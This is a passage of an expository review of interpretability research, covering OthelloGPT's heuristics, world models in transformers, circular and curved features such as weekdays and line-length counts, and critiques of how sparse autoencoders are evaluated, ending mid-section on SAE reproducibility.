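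The choice of question mattered so much because a piece's colour depends on the product of two variables. Let $m$ be 1 if the piece belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent, and let $t$ be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The piece is black when $m \times t = 1$. If the four combinations of $m$ and $t$ are equally common, this product is uncorrelated with either variable, so no weighted sum of the two can recover it.

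These results showed that the model works out the board from the moves, then the legal moves from the board. They did not show how it does either step. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues, 2024) looked for the mechanisms.

For the first step, they traced one rule in detail. If A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied, neuron 421 of layer 1 pushes the model's internal state for B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A neuron in layer 0 switches neuron 421 off if B4 is empty, using information that three attention heads bring from earlier moves. The rule is only roughly right because it depends on whether B4 and C4 are occupied, not on who owns them. It therefore sometimes fires when it shouldn't, and later layers have to correct the error. The probes' readings for a square often rise and fall several times over the first five layers, as they would if many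 such rules were pushing them in different directions.

The model seems to use a more systematic method, however, to tell occupied squares from empty ones. One attention head brings in the square played one move ago, another brings in the square played two moves ago, and the team guessed that other heads do the same for earlier moves.

The results for the second step are more complete. Othello has 1,036 patterns of pieces that make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. Lin and colleagues treated each neuron as an on-or-off detector and compared it with these patterns on 60,000 positions. They scored the match with F1, which reaches 1 only if the neuron is on for every position containing one of its patterns and off for all the others. They found 610 neurons scoring above 0.99 for a group of patterns that all make the same move legal. Neurons of this kind in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2%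 of all the patterns. With a cut-off of 0.9, and counting all neurons, coverage was 90.6%.

Ablation gave weaker results. Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by only 1.5% on average, and changed the probabilities of other squares by 0.03%. The effect was specific to the neuron's move but small, perhaps because several neurons detect the same pattern. Removing pattern neurons in the last layer raised the probability of their moves by an average of 15%, so these neurons suppress those moves. The team suggests that they even out the predictions, since every legal move was equally likely in the training games. Other neurons fire at certain stages of the game regardless of the moves played. These are useful because some squares, such as the corners, can't be reached in the first few moves.

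Lin and colleagues' best guess was that the model uses a bag of independent heuristics, although they could not rule out that it also contains a single compact algorithm. Their evidence is strong for the second step, but for the first step, where a compact algorithm would be most interesting, it rests mostly on one worked example and the probe readings.

A comment under the post gives a good reason to expect messy rules there. The obvious way to work out the board, updating it move by move, takes up to 60 sequential steps, but the model has only eight layers. It also can't reuse its earlier answers. If it finishes each board in layer 5, the finished board from move 29 is available at move 30 only after layer 5, when the board for move 30 should already be done. The model therefore has to work from half-finished boards, and rules that are probably right may be close to the best it can do.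 If so, the bag of heuristics may have more to do with the architecture of transformers than with any general tendency of training to produce shallow rules.

The model still represents the board linearly, and the study explains how it builds and uses that representation. OthelloGPT doesn't test superposition, because its residual stream has more dimensions than the board needs. Representing the three possible states of each square takes two directions, so the 64 squares need only 128 of the 512 dimensions.

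### Later tests: Othello, orbits and taxis

Singh and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the 2024 study, tried to find the rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts how strongly it fires from up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the last move. In layer 5, the trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The model still predicted legal moves well when the team replaced such neurons with their trees across whole layers, but it did much worse when they deleted the neurons instead. This is better evidence than a high F1 score because it tests whether the rules can replace the neurons in the model.

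Their finer test gave a less clear result. For each square, the team deleted the neurons that detect one pattern, then compared positions where this pattern made the move legal with positions where a different pattern did. With squares near the centre excluded, the move's probability fell by 0.062 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. It fell below 1% of its original value in 7.7% of the first kind of position and 0.8% of the second. The neurons roughly follow their rules, but deleting them still has half the average effect where their rules don't apply, and the model usually gives the move a fair probability even after the deletion. Singh and colleagues conclude that the rules exist alongside more distributed computation.

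Singh and colleagues name one example, the circuits described in Maar's (2025) *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, which pass changes of ownership from move to move. They class these circuits as explicitly not rule-based. The two teams use the word "rule" differently, since Maar's write-up defines a set of rules, each with a direction, a number of pieces to flip and a square where the line ends.

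A network can also have a world model without using it. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, could read the board linearly even from a single-layer Othello network, but only deeper networks used this representation to choose moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, accept that OthelloGPT has a world model and also relies on brittle heuristics. In their view, a world model that fits only approximately may explain only part of what a network does.

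Results outside Othello are mixed. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) describes work by Vafa and colleagues on transformers trained on planetary orbits. The models predicted the orbits very accurately, but the researchers found no sign that the models represented gravitational forces, even after training on 20 billion tokens. We would expect this if the models had learned good local rules but no physics, though a failed search is weak evidence that a representation is absent.

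A second model from Vafa and colleagues seemed from its outputs to be another such case, but Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, found an accurate street map in its activations. Vafa and colleagues had trained transformers on taxi rides through Manhattan, each given as a start, a destination and a list of turns. The best one made legal turns 99% of the time, but the street map they reconstructed from its outputs was full of impossible roads, and they concluded that the model was very far from having learned the real one.

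Each of about 4,500 intersections had its own direction, and these directions occupied a small part of the residual stream, with 90% of their variance in 244 dimensions. For nearly every intersection, the researchers could tell from the activations when the taxi was there. To change the taxi's represented location, they subtracted the direction for its true location and added the direction for another intersection next to the destination. For 94% of the intersections they could test, the model made the correct turn from the new location more than half the time.

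The illegal turns came mostly from the model misidentifying its current intersection. When the signal for the true intersection was weak, noise could make the signal for another intersection stronger, and the model then favoured turns that were legal there. This happened mainly on long rides that were still far from their destination, which were rare in training. When Beckmann and colleagues kept adding the correct intersection's direction during the ride, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. They attribute most of these errors to interference between overlapping features, although in 29% of the illegal turns the competing intersection's direction hardly overlapped with the true one.

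Outputs that look like a collection of bad rules can come from a good map in superposition, so odd mistakes alone don't show that a model uses a bag of heuristics. But the training data made a large difference. The model above was trained on random routes. In a model trained on shortest routes, the team could read only 12.7% of intersections as reliably, and 28% of that model's rides included an illegal turn. The good map also works very locally, since each intersection's direction directly raises the scores of the turns that are legal there. A supporter of the heuristics account could fairly describe this as thousands of look-up rules with superposed features as their inputs.

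### Does the account predict circles and lines?

Models seem to arrange the days of the week in a circle and years along a line. According to the heuristics post, such shapes are consistent with the hypothesis because certain classes of heuristics could use specialised structures. For example, a line for years could serve as a timeline for historical events.

The way the model represents weekdays is consistent with the hypothesis, but this is only weak evidence for it. Seven look-up rules, one per weekday, would work just as well if the model represented the days as seven unrelated directions, and nobody would have counted that arrangement against the hypothesis.

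The heuristics account needs extra assumptions to predict that a model arranges the days of the week in a circle. A single neuron can separate the days only with a straight cut. If the days lie on a circle, a straight cut can make 44 of the 128 possible selections of days: every run of neighbours, such as Friday to Sunday, plus all of them and none of them. If the days are spread out over six dimensions, a single cut can make any of the 128. A circle is therefore a good arrangement if the model's rules mostly treat neighbouring days alike and dimensions are scarce. Scarcity is the starting point of the superposition account, so the heuristics account predicts the circle only by adopting an assumption from the superposition account. Similarly, rules about years, such as "before 1945", need only one direction and a different threshold for each rule, so a line serves them all with the fewest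 dimensions.

The taxi model fits this kind of reasoning better. Its intersections form 104 groups according to which turns are legal, and 91% of their directions are closer to the average of their own group than to that of any other. Intersections with the same legal turns tend to be close together, so when the model mixes up two of them, the next turn is often still legal. Someone could have predicted this arrangement from what the model does with its features, but not from the need to save space alone. A comparable prediction for the weekdays would have to derive the circle from the rules that use them.

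### Two objections

The author thinks the hypothesis's biggest weakness is that a large enough bag of heuristics can reproduce anything. At the extreme, a table with one rule for every possible input would describe any network perfectly without explaining anything. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo makes a related complaint about *shard theory*, the idea that a trained system's values consist of many separate influences that become active in different situations. He says that it isn't even a hypothesis, and mostly restates the default assumption of many machine-learning researchers that networks are "just a set of heuristics".

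The author replies that the hypothesis could be proved wrong, because it implies that people will be able to understand the rules. This reply works only if someone fixes in advance how many rules are allowed and how simple they must be. The post's guess of up to a million rules per run, sorted with the help of other models, is very generous. Singh and colleagues ran a real test by setting a limit of four questions per neuron, and the result was mixed, with more than half of the neurons in layer 5 falling short of their cut-off.

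Even simple, readable rules might together make up a single algorithm. Another comment on Lin and colleagues' post points out that an ordinary program for finding legal moves also performs a long series of local checks. A network that ran all of these checks at once would look like many unrelated rules. The comment suggests asking whether some short description generates the whole list. If every rule were the same pattern moved to a different part of the board, the "bag" would be one algorithm written out many times. Lin and colleagues report that the rule they traced in layer 1 does not carry over to other parts of the board. This counts against a shared template, but it is only one rule, and most versions of the heuristics account have no such test.

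The other objection is that researchers find simple rules because simple rules are easy to find. The author concedes that this bias is "certainly contaminating our evidence". It affects the Othello work directly. Lin and colleagues began with a list of 1,036 patterns and looked for neurons that matched them, and Singh and colleagues' trees would miss any neuron that depends on five conditions or on a continuous quantity. The best protection is to replace parts of the model with the proposed rules and measure how much of its behaviour stays the same, as Singh and colleagues did. They could do this because a few hundred yes-or-no facts describe an Othello position completely. Nobody has such a list for text, so anyone trying the same experiment on a language model must first choose which properties the rules can use.

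## The case for features with more than one dimension

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels and colleagues work out the variant of superposition in which one feature can fill a plane or a larger subspace, so that its values can lie on a circle or a curve. On their *multi-dimensional superposition hypothesis*, an activation $h$ is still a sparse sum of features:

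$$h = \sum_i V_i f_i$$

Here $f_i$ is a short list of coordinates instead of a single number, and the columns of $V_i$ are the directions in which the model writes them. A weekday circle would have two coordinates and span a plane. The subspaces of different features must be nearly perpendicular, meaning that no unit vector in one has a dot product larger than some small $\delta$ with any unit vector in another. If every feature has one coordinate, this is the ordinary superposition hypothesis.

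Larger features take up more room. Engels and colleagues prove that a model of width $m$ can fit at least

$$\frac{1}{q}\, e^{C\delta^2 m/q^2}$$

features of $q$ dimensions each, where $C$ is a constant. This is still exponential in the width, but the exponent shrinks with the square of $q$. Their upper limit is far higher, so the true cost is unknown. If it is close to the lower figure, training has a strong reason to give each feature as few dimensions as possible.

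### When a plane is one feature

Any two-dimensional feature could be described as two one-dimensional features, one for each axis, so the hypothesis needs a test for when that description is fair. Engels and colleagues call a feature *reducible* if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits them into two groups that are either statistically independent or never active together, and *irreducible* otherwise.

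Latitude and longitude are their example of independent parts. If knowing a town's latitude doesn't help predict its longitude, the two are separate features that happen to be active on the same texts. Real latitudes and longitudes are only roughly independent, since most towns near 50° south are in Patagonia.

Dog breeds are an example of parts that never occur together. Suppose a model gives each breed its own axis, so that a text about a poodle has the value 1 on the poodle axis and 0 on all the others. Only one axis is active at a time, so the breeds reduce to a set of one-dimensional features rather than forming one large feature.

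Seven weekdays spaced around a circle can't be reduced in either way. If the two coordinates were independent, every value of one would occur with every value of the other, and the points would form a complete grid. If the coordinates were never active together, all the points would lie on two perpendicular lines. A straight line crosses a circle at most twice, so either arrangement can place at most four points on a circle.

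The formal version of the second condition is looser than this, and requires only that some share of the points lie exactly on a line. Seven exact points always meet it, because a line through Monday and Thursday already contains two of them. Real activations are noisy, however, and Engels and colleagues replace the yes-or-no conditions with two scores:

- The *separability index* measures how much one coordinate reveals about the other, at the rotation where it reveals least. It is zero if the parts are independent.
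- The *mixture index* is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a line (or, with more coordinates, a flat surface). For seven equally common weekdays on a perfect circle, it is two sevenths, or 29%. For seven dog breeds with an axis each, it is six sevenths, because six of the seven have the value 0 on any given axis.

An irreducible feature should have a high separability index and a low mixture index.

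Both scores depend only on how the activations are distributed, so a feature could pass even if the model used its two coordinates for unrelated purposes. Engels and colleagues considered a definition based on interventions, but it would apply only to a particular set of prompts, and they wanted to search without choosing a task first.

Olah's note in Anthropic's updates allows for multi-dimensional features and describes each as a continuous collection of one-dimensional ones. Each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, and moving outwards along it makes the feature stronger without changing its meaning. A probe or a steering experiment for Tuesday alone would find an ordinary direction. Olah thought it would be more natural to treat the whole circle as one feature if it were continuous, with midnight on Tuesday between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues ran a small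 test of such in-between times.

### The search for circles

SAEs should be able to find circles even though each latent is one-dimensional. An SAE that used only two latents for a circle's plane would need both of them active for most points, which the sparsity penalty discourages. With enough latents, it should instead spread many of them around the circle, so that each covers a short arc. Neighbouring latents then point in similar directions, and a search for groups of similar latents should find them. Engels and colleagues tried this on artificial data with two circles in separate planes, and the groups matched the planes.

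They then applied the method to GPT-2 small, a model that OpenAI released in 2019:

1. They sorted about 25,000 latents from layer 7 into 1,000 clusters, according to the angles between their directions.
2. For each cluster, they rebuilt the model's activations using only the latents in that cluster, leaving out any text on which none of them was active.
3. They plotted the rebuilt activations on pairs of successive principal components and calculated the two indices for each plot. A cluster's overall score was its average separability index multiplied by one minus its average mixture index.

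They also looked at about 500 of the clusters by eye. In three, the points formed circles, with the days of the week, the months of the year and the years of the 20th century each arranged in order. These clusters ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively out of 1,000 by overall score.

The team calculated the ranks after it had spotted the circles, so the ranks are a check on the score. Someone who had examined only the 30 best-scoring clusters would have found all three circles. But the result for months is fragile, because another way of combining the two indices ranked that cluster 105th and the other two 8th and 12th.

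The circles appear in the second and third principal components. The first component tracks how strongly the feature is active, so the full shape is closer to a cone, as expected from Olah's description.

For the open model Mistral 7B, the team trained its own SAEs, each with 65,536 latents. At layer 8, it linked each latent to its two closest neighbours and dropped any link with a cosine similarity below 0.5 (cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones). This gave about 2,700 clusters. The team inspected roughly 2,000 of them and again found circles for days and months, but nothing else that was clearly irreducible.

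### Moving a weekday around its circle

To find out whether models use the circles, Engels and colleagues wrote prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". There are 49 weekday prompts, covering seven days and shifts of one to seven days, and 144 month prompts. They tested GPT-2 small, Mistral 7B and Meta's Llama 3 8B.

| Model | Weekdays correct (of 49) | Months correct (of 144) |
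|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| GPT-2 small | 8 | 10 |

Guessing would get about 7 of the weekday problems and 12 of the month problems right. GPT-2 small therefore can't do the arithmetic, even though it has clear circles for both weekdays and months. So finding a circle in a model's activations doesn't show that the model calculates with it.

For the two larger models, the team tried to change the starting day. At the token for that day, they reduced the activation to its five main principal components. They then fitted a *circular probe*, a linear map from those five numbers to the day's position on a circle,

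$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

where $\alpha$ is 0 for Monday, 1 for Tuesday and so on. To turn Monday into Thursday, they wrote Thursday's ideal position into the plane that the probe reads, and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. The averaging removed any other trace of Monday that later layers might have used.

In the early layers, intervening on the circle changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about Thursday. It usually worked better than replacing the five principal components, but that comparison is biased in the circle's favour because the five-component patch left the rest of the activation unchanged, including any traces of the original day. The circle's effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

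The team also moved the point off the circle. At layer 5 of Mistral, they tried 100 angles and distances from zero to twice the circle's radius, and recorded which day the model then favoured as its answer. They concluded that the angle encodes the day.

A probe fitted with the right answers might find a circle that the model doesn't use, so the team repeated the test with the plane from the SAE clusters. They measured success by the logit of the original answer minus the logit of the new one, so lower scores are better. A score of −2 means the model gives the new answer about seven times the probability of the old one. At layer 8 of Mistral, the SAE plane scored −2.01 on average and the circular probe −2.58. When the team used the same two planes at layer 6 without refitting them, the SAE plane scored −2.32 and the circular probe 0.03. The clustering had found a plane that works across several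 layers, although the SAE was trained without weekday labels.

These experiments show that the circle at the weekday token carries the input that later layers need. Two coordinates give those layers enough information to determine the day in the prompt. This is evidence of the second grade, so it leaves open how the model computes the sum from there.

### Why so few?

Engels and colleagues inspected some 2,500 clusters in two models and found circular features for days, months and years. They were puzzled not to find more multi-dimensional features and offered four explanations: they may have failed to interpret some high-scoring clusters, most such features may have more than two dimensions, the clustering may be too weak to find them, or there may not be many.

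Later work makes the last explanation less likely. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) wrote template sentences that differ only in one continuous concept, such as a person's age or a temperature, and applied PCA to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The activations for ages, temperatures and colours all lay on smooth curves or surfaces. Colours formed a bowl, with hue running around it and lightness as another dimension. Moving activations between points on these shapes changed the model's output gradually.

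Bhalla and colleagues also found that SAEs often spread one curve across many latents, and that similarity of direction alone may not be enough to identify which latents belong together. This supports the third explanation. But their templates vary one property and hold almost everything else fixed, so some orderly shape was likely to appear. The number of irreducible features a model uses on ordinary text is still unknown.

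### How a Claude model counts characters

The most complete account of a model using a curve concerns a humble task. Old emails, court rulings and source code often have a maximum line width, and a model that predicts such text well must predict where the lines break. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku does this. (A *manifold* is a smooth shape such as a curve or a surface.)

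In the paper's main example, a text has lines of at most 50 characters, and the current line has reached 42 with the words "also called". The next word should be "aluminum", which needs ten characters with its space and full stop. Only eight are left, so Haiku predicts a line break. When the element is tin instead, the word fits and Haiku writes it. To make these predictions, the model needs the number of characters so far, the line width, the difference between them and the length of the next word. It receives none of these as input, because tokens don't come labelled with their lengths.

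After the second layer, a linear probe can predict the character count almost perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 0.985, but this alone doesn't show that the count lies along a straight line. The team's *crosscoder*, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers, contained ten latents that each respond to a range of counts. One is active from about 35 to 55 characters and another from about 45 to 65, and the ranges get wider as the count increases.

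The team then averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. The 150 averages follow a twisting curve, and six principal components capture 95% of their variance. Deleting this six-dimensional subspace made the model's predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. When the team replaced the average for 42 characters with the average for another count, the model changed its prediction of whether the line would break before "aluminum".

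Training may produce a curve in six dimensions as a compromise that keeps neighbouring counts similar, distant ones easy to tell apart, and all the vectors similar in length. If the counts were evenly spaced on a straight line, the point for 150 would be 150 times as far from the origin as the point for 1, and reducing the spacing to shorten that distance would let noise blur neighbouring counts together. Transformers also rescale their activations before most steps, which squeezes distant points on a line closer together. Giving each count its own perpendicular direction would keep the counts apart, but it would take 150 dimensions, and 42 would be no more like 43 than like 140.

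Packing the curve into so few dimensions makes it ripple. As two counts get further apart, the similarity of their vectors falls below zero and then rises again. Gurnee and colleagues reproduced this in a simulation with 100 points on a six-dimensional sphere, where each point attracts its nearest neighbours and repels the rest. Olah's note had anticipated the resulting problem for researchers, who might dismiss the later principal components as noise when the first few show a clean shape, even though the later ones may be essential to keeping the points apart.

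### Comparing the count with the line width

The tokens for line breaks hold the width of the preceding line, on a curve much like the one for the character count. Attention heads compare the two. A head's score for attending from one token to another is a dot product, taken after the head has applied a linear map to each token's vector. To see why curves help, suppose that both quantities lay on a simple circle, with a count of $i$ at angle $i\omega$ and a width of $w$ at angle $w\omega$. If the head rotates the count forward by $\epsilon\omega$, the score is proportional to

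$$\cos\big((w - i - \epsilon)\,\omega\big)$$

The score peaks when exactly $\epsilon$ characters are left, whatever the line width, so the same rotation works for every document. This holds as long as the circle is large enough that lines don't wrap around it.

The real curves are more complicated, but the team found the same pattern in the head's weights. Before the head applies its maps, the direction for a count is most similar to the direction for the same width, with a cosine similarity of only about 0.25. Afterwards, the similarity is close to 1 and peaks where the width is slightly larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full.

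Gurnee and colleagues argue that a single dimension could not support this comparison. If the count $i$ and width $w$ lay on straight lines, their dot product would be a multiple of $i \times w$. That product is 2,000 for 40 characters on a 50-character line and 9,000 for 90 characters on a 100-character line, though both lines have ten characters left. This argument goes slightly too far, because a head could compute the difference directly if each vector also had a constant entry, as in $(i, 1)\cdot(1, -w) = i - w$. The argument from noise and rescaling is a better explanation for the curve.

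A single such head can't distinguish every number of characters left. One head's output, for example, is nearly the same with 5 characters left as with 17. Other heads rotate the curve by different amounts, and their outputs change most where the first head's output barely changes. The outputs add up to a two-dimensional curve on which the possible numbers of characters left are evenly spaced.

In the last step, near the end of the model, the number of characters left on the line and the length of the next word lie in almost perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary separates the cases where the word fits from those where it is too long. The team placed such a boundary using average activations and tested it on real text. Given one position where the line should break and one where it shouldn't, the boundary ranked them correctly 91% of the time.

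### A curve built from rules of thumb

The way Haiku builds the character count looks more like the heuristics account. Five attention heads in the first layer do most of the early computation, and each makes a rough estimate from the number of tokens since the last line break. For example, one head attends to the line break for about the first four tokens of a line and pushes the estimate towards 5 to 20 characters. Once it no longer attends to the line break at all, the line must have about eight tokens, so the head pushes the estimate towards 40 characters. It then adjusts the estimate up if the recent tokens are long and down if they are short.

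Each of these five heads writes along a nearly straight ray, and the curve appears only when their outputs are summed. Together they predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.93. Heads in the second layer refine the estimate, and 11 heads from both layers reach 0.97. So a smooth curve can come from several narrow rules rather than an elegant counting algorithm, and finding the curve alone would not have revealed this.

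The team also used the mechanism to predict an error, which it then tested. Some of the heads that normally attend to the previous line break also attend to the string "@@", a delimiter in *git diffs*, which are listings of changes to computer code. If "@@" in ordinary prose causes Haiku to measure from the wrong place, its line breaks should go wrong. The team inserted the string into the aluminum prompt without changing the line's length, and this disrupted the line-break prediction. They then tried 180 pairs of characters. Most left the line break as the top prediction. The few that disrupted it badly were mostly related to code, and many of these also drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break.

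This is evidence of the third grade, which the weekday experiments did not provide. The team identified heads that take the curve as input, worked out from the heads' weights how they transform it, and used this account to predict a mistake. The account is still missing some parts, such as how Haiku combines the widths of several earlier lines and how it handles words of more than one token.

### Latents and curves as two descriptions

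The ten latents and the curve describe the same thing. At most counts, about two neighbouring latents are active, and blending them gives a point on the curve between their directions. Together, the ten latents closely reproduce all 150 average activations, with slight kinks near each latent's direction. The comparison of count and width can be described with curves as one rotation, or with latents as a long list of links, such as one between a latent for counts of 35 to 50 and one for widths of 40 to 60.

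The head shifts every count by roughly the same amount, which a rotation of the curve explains. In a list of links between the ten latents, that regularity would look like a coincidence repeated for every pair. Gurnee and colleagues call the extra parts in this longer description a "complexity tax". Someone who prefers one-dimensional features could still say that the latents are the real units and the curve is only the result of blending them. This view has some support, since crosscoders of three different sizes found latents with very similar ranges, so the division into ten doesn't seem arbitrary.

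However, the curve was harder to find than the latents. The team first tried to understand the task with probes and patching, but made little progress because it was probing for quantities that the model doesn't represent cleanly. The team learned from the latents which quantities to look for and on which tokens. Describing the curve also required a variable that the team could name and measure. The team relied on latents alone for the part of the computation that selects the word "aluminum".

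### The same curve in other models

Haiku's weights are not public, but open models have similar curves. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of models on text with 150-character lines. In Llama 3.1 8B, three principal components captured 97% of the variance in the average activations for each count. Probes worked best at layers 3 to 6 in most models, later than in Haiku. A 410-million-parameter Pythia model predicted 64% of the line breaks, while the larger GPT-2 XL predicted only 20%, a gap T-Tech attributes mainly to differences in training data.

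In the first two principal components, Llama's curve makes one full turn in about 155 characters, close to the length of the lines in the test. The length of that turn may reflect the range of counts in the test more than the model, because PCA tends to convert any gradual change into waves that fit the range of the data. These results are also only correlations.

In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a helix, a curve shaped like a coiled spring, in the activations at layer 5 of Llama 3.1 8B. Deleting its three dimensions made the model's line breaks much less accurate, while deleting three random dimensions had almost no effect. They then trained a small set of extra weights to move the activations towards a perfect helix, without rewarding correct line breaks. The average error fell from 13.5 characters to 7.3, compared with 4.6 for ordinary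 training on the task.

Another experiment by Todd and colleagues complicates what looks like strong support for the helix as the model's working variable. They copied only the cleaned-up helix coordinates from the retrained model into the original one, and the error fell only slightly, to 12.9. The model needs the helix to break lines well, but a noisy helix is not the main cause of its mistakes. Most of the improvement from training towards the perfect helix must have come from changes to other parts of the activations.

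## Whether sparse autoencoders find a model's units or impose their own

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) describes every activation as a sum of a few directions, because its design allows no other description. An SAE trained on activations made of curves, or of pure noise, would still produce a dictionary of directions. So the dictionary alone can't show that the model stores its features as a sparse sum. The evidence has to come from comparisons with artificial data in which the experimenter planted the features, with random directions, with untrained models, and between SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights.

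### Splitting and absorption

In *feature splitting*, an SAE splits one feature of the model into many latents. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026), in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the example of the months, which Mistral 7B arranges in a ring. They selected the latents that respond to month names and got 77. They also built an SAE variant whose entries are small subspaces instead of single directions. The same kind of selection in this variant gave 8 entries, one of which held the whole ring in calendar order.

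Part of the cause is geometric. Suppose a feature's values fill a circle of radius 1, and the SAE uses only one latent for each value. If $N$ latents point in evenly spaced directions around the circle, the worst-placed values are an angle of $\pi/N$ from the nearest latent, which leaves an error of $\sin(\pi/N)$. Getting the error down to 10% takes 32 latents, and getting it down to 1% takes 315. Dalili and Mahdavi prove a general version. If a feature fills $d$ dimensions and the SAE uses at most $k$ latents for it at a time, with $k$ smaller than $d$, the number of latents grows at least as fast as

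$$\left(\frac{1}{\varepsilon}\right)^{(d-k)/k}$$

as the permitted error $\varepsilon$ shrinks.

If the SAE can use two latents at a time for the circle, a few directions are enough to reconstruct every point exactly. The penalty on total latent strength still favours extra latents that point at particular values. Dalili and Mahdavi prove that adding such a latent lowers the average loss on a feature that fills its subspace evenly, as long as the penalty isn't too large. Their proof doesn't cover *TopK* SAEs, which have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ strongest latents for each activation.

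*Absorption* affects features that form a hierarchy. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, uses the example of animals and dogs. Every text about a dog is also about an animal, so a faithful dictionary would have a latent for each, and both would fire on a text about a dog. But the sparsity penalty is smaller if one latent, pointing along the sum of the two directions, fires instead of two. Training can therefore produce a "dog" latent that includes the animal direction, and an "animal" latent that fires on cats and horses but not on dogs. Someone who used the "animal" latent to detect texts about animals would miss the ones about dogs, and could not discover this from the latent's strongest examples.

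Splitting and absorption can both lower the loss that the SAE is trained on. More training is therefore unlikely to remove them.

### Looking for planted features

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested SAEs on artificial activations built exactly as the superposition hypothesis describes. They placed 3,200 random feature directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and gave each SAE the correct dictionary size and number of active latents.

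When all the features were equally common, a TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Three other popular designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variance. One found only 3 of 3,200 features. In a second test, some features were up to 20,000 times as common as others, which is closer to real text. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but the TopK SAE recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7% to 9%, nearly all of them among the most common.

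The TopK result shows that an SAE can find superposed features if they exist, but the other results show that researchers can't tell from good reconstruction whether it has found them.

Plascencia's own experiment looks even worse for SAEs, but this probably reflects its set-up more than SAEs in general. It planted 256 features in 64 dimensions, made some of them nested like "dog" within "animal", and trained 200 SAEs with the older kind of penalty. None recovered the full set, although their reconstructions were nearly perfect, and none showed the expected merging of nested features. However, even with eight or fewer planted features per sample, the SAEs used more than 64 latents on average, more than the space has dimensions, so they never found sparse sums.

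### Random directions and untrained models

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues asked how well an SAE could do on these scores if it had learned very little. They trained SAEs with 73,728 latents on activations from Google's Gemma 2 2B, and compared them with three handicapped versions:

- In one, the latents' directions were random and stayed fixed, while the encoder, which decides when each latent fires, could still learn.
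- In another, the encoder's weights were random and fixed, and only the firing thresholds and the directions could learn.
- In the third, the directions could move, but only while their cosine similarity to their random starting points stayed at or above 0.8.

The headline comparisons were close:

| Score | Fully trained SAE | Handicapped SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 |
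| Interpretability | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 |

To test interpretability, one language model writes a description of each latent, and another uses it to predict which texts will activate the latent. Probing measures how well individual latents classify texts, for example by sentiment, where guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing replaces latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as that Parisians speak French.

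The directions in the third version could change more than "close to random" suggests. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to any chosen direction perpendicular to the starting one. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so these latents could learn a great deal. The stricter versions are better controls, and they did worse on some scores. With fixed random directions, the SAE explained 58% of the variance and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on causal editing. It could still match the fully trained SAE on probing, where both scored 0.70 in one comparison. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will track almost any concept by chance.

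The probing score therefore provides almost no evidence that an SAE has found the model's features, while reconstruction and causal editing provide some. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not as a verdict on SAEs themselves.

The other control randomises the language model instead of the SAE. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. In many settings, especially with the larger models, latents from the random copies had interpretability scores similar to those from the trained models. Scores fell to near chance only when the team replaced each token's vector with fresh noise every time the token appeared.

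This is probably because text itself is sparse. Each token has a fixed vector, even in an untrained model, and random layers preserve much of this structure, so an SAE can find a latent for a particular word even if the model has learned nothing. One latent from an untrained model fired on "trainers", whether the text was about tennis coaches, medical training equipment or running shoes.

Latents in the later layers of trained models respond to a wider variety of tokens than those in the random copies, which stay tied to one or a few tokens. The scores don't capture this difference. Some of the broad latents in trained models still fit their descriptions well, while the broader ones in the random copies tend to fit poorly. So a latent that fires on many different words for the same idea is much better evidence that the model has learned something than one that fires on a single word, even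 if both fit their descriptions very well.

### Do two runs find the same latents?

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations in the same order, changing only the SAEs' random starting weights. Each SAE had 16,384 latents and used 64 at a time. They counted two latents from different runs as a match if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

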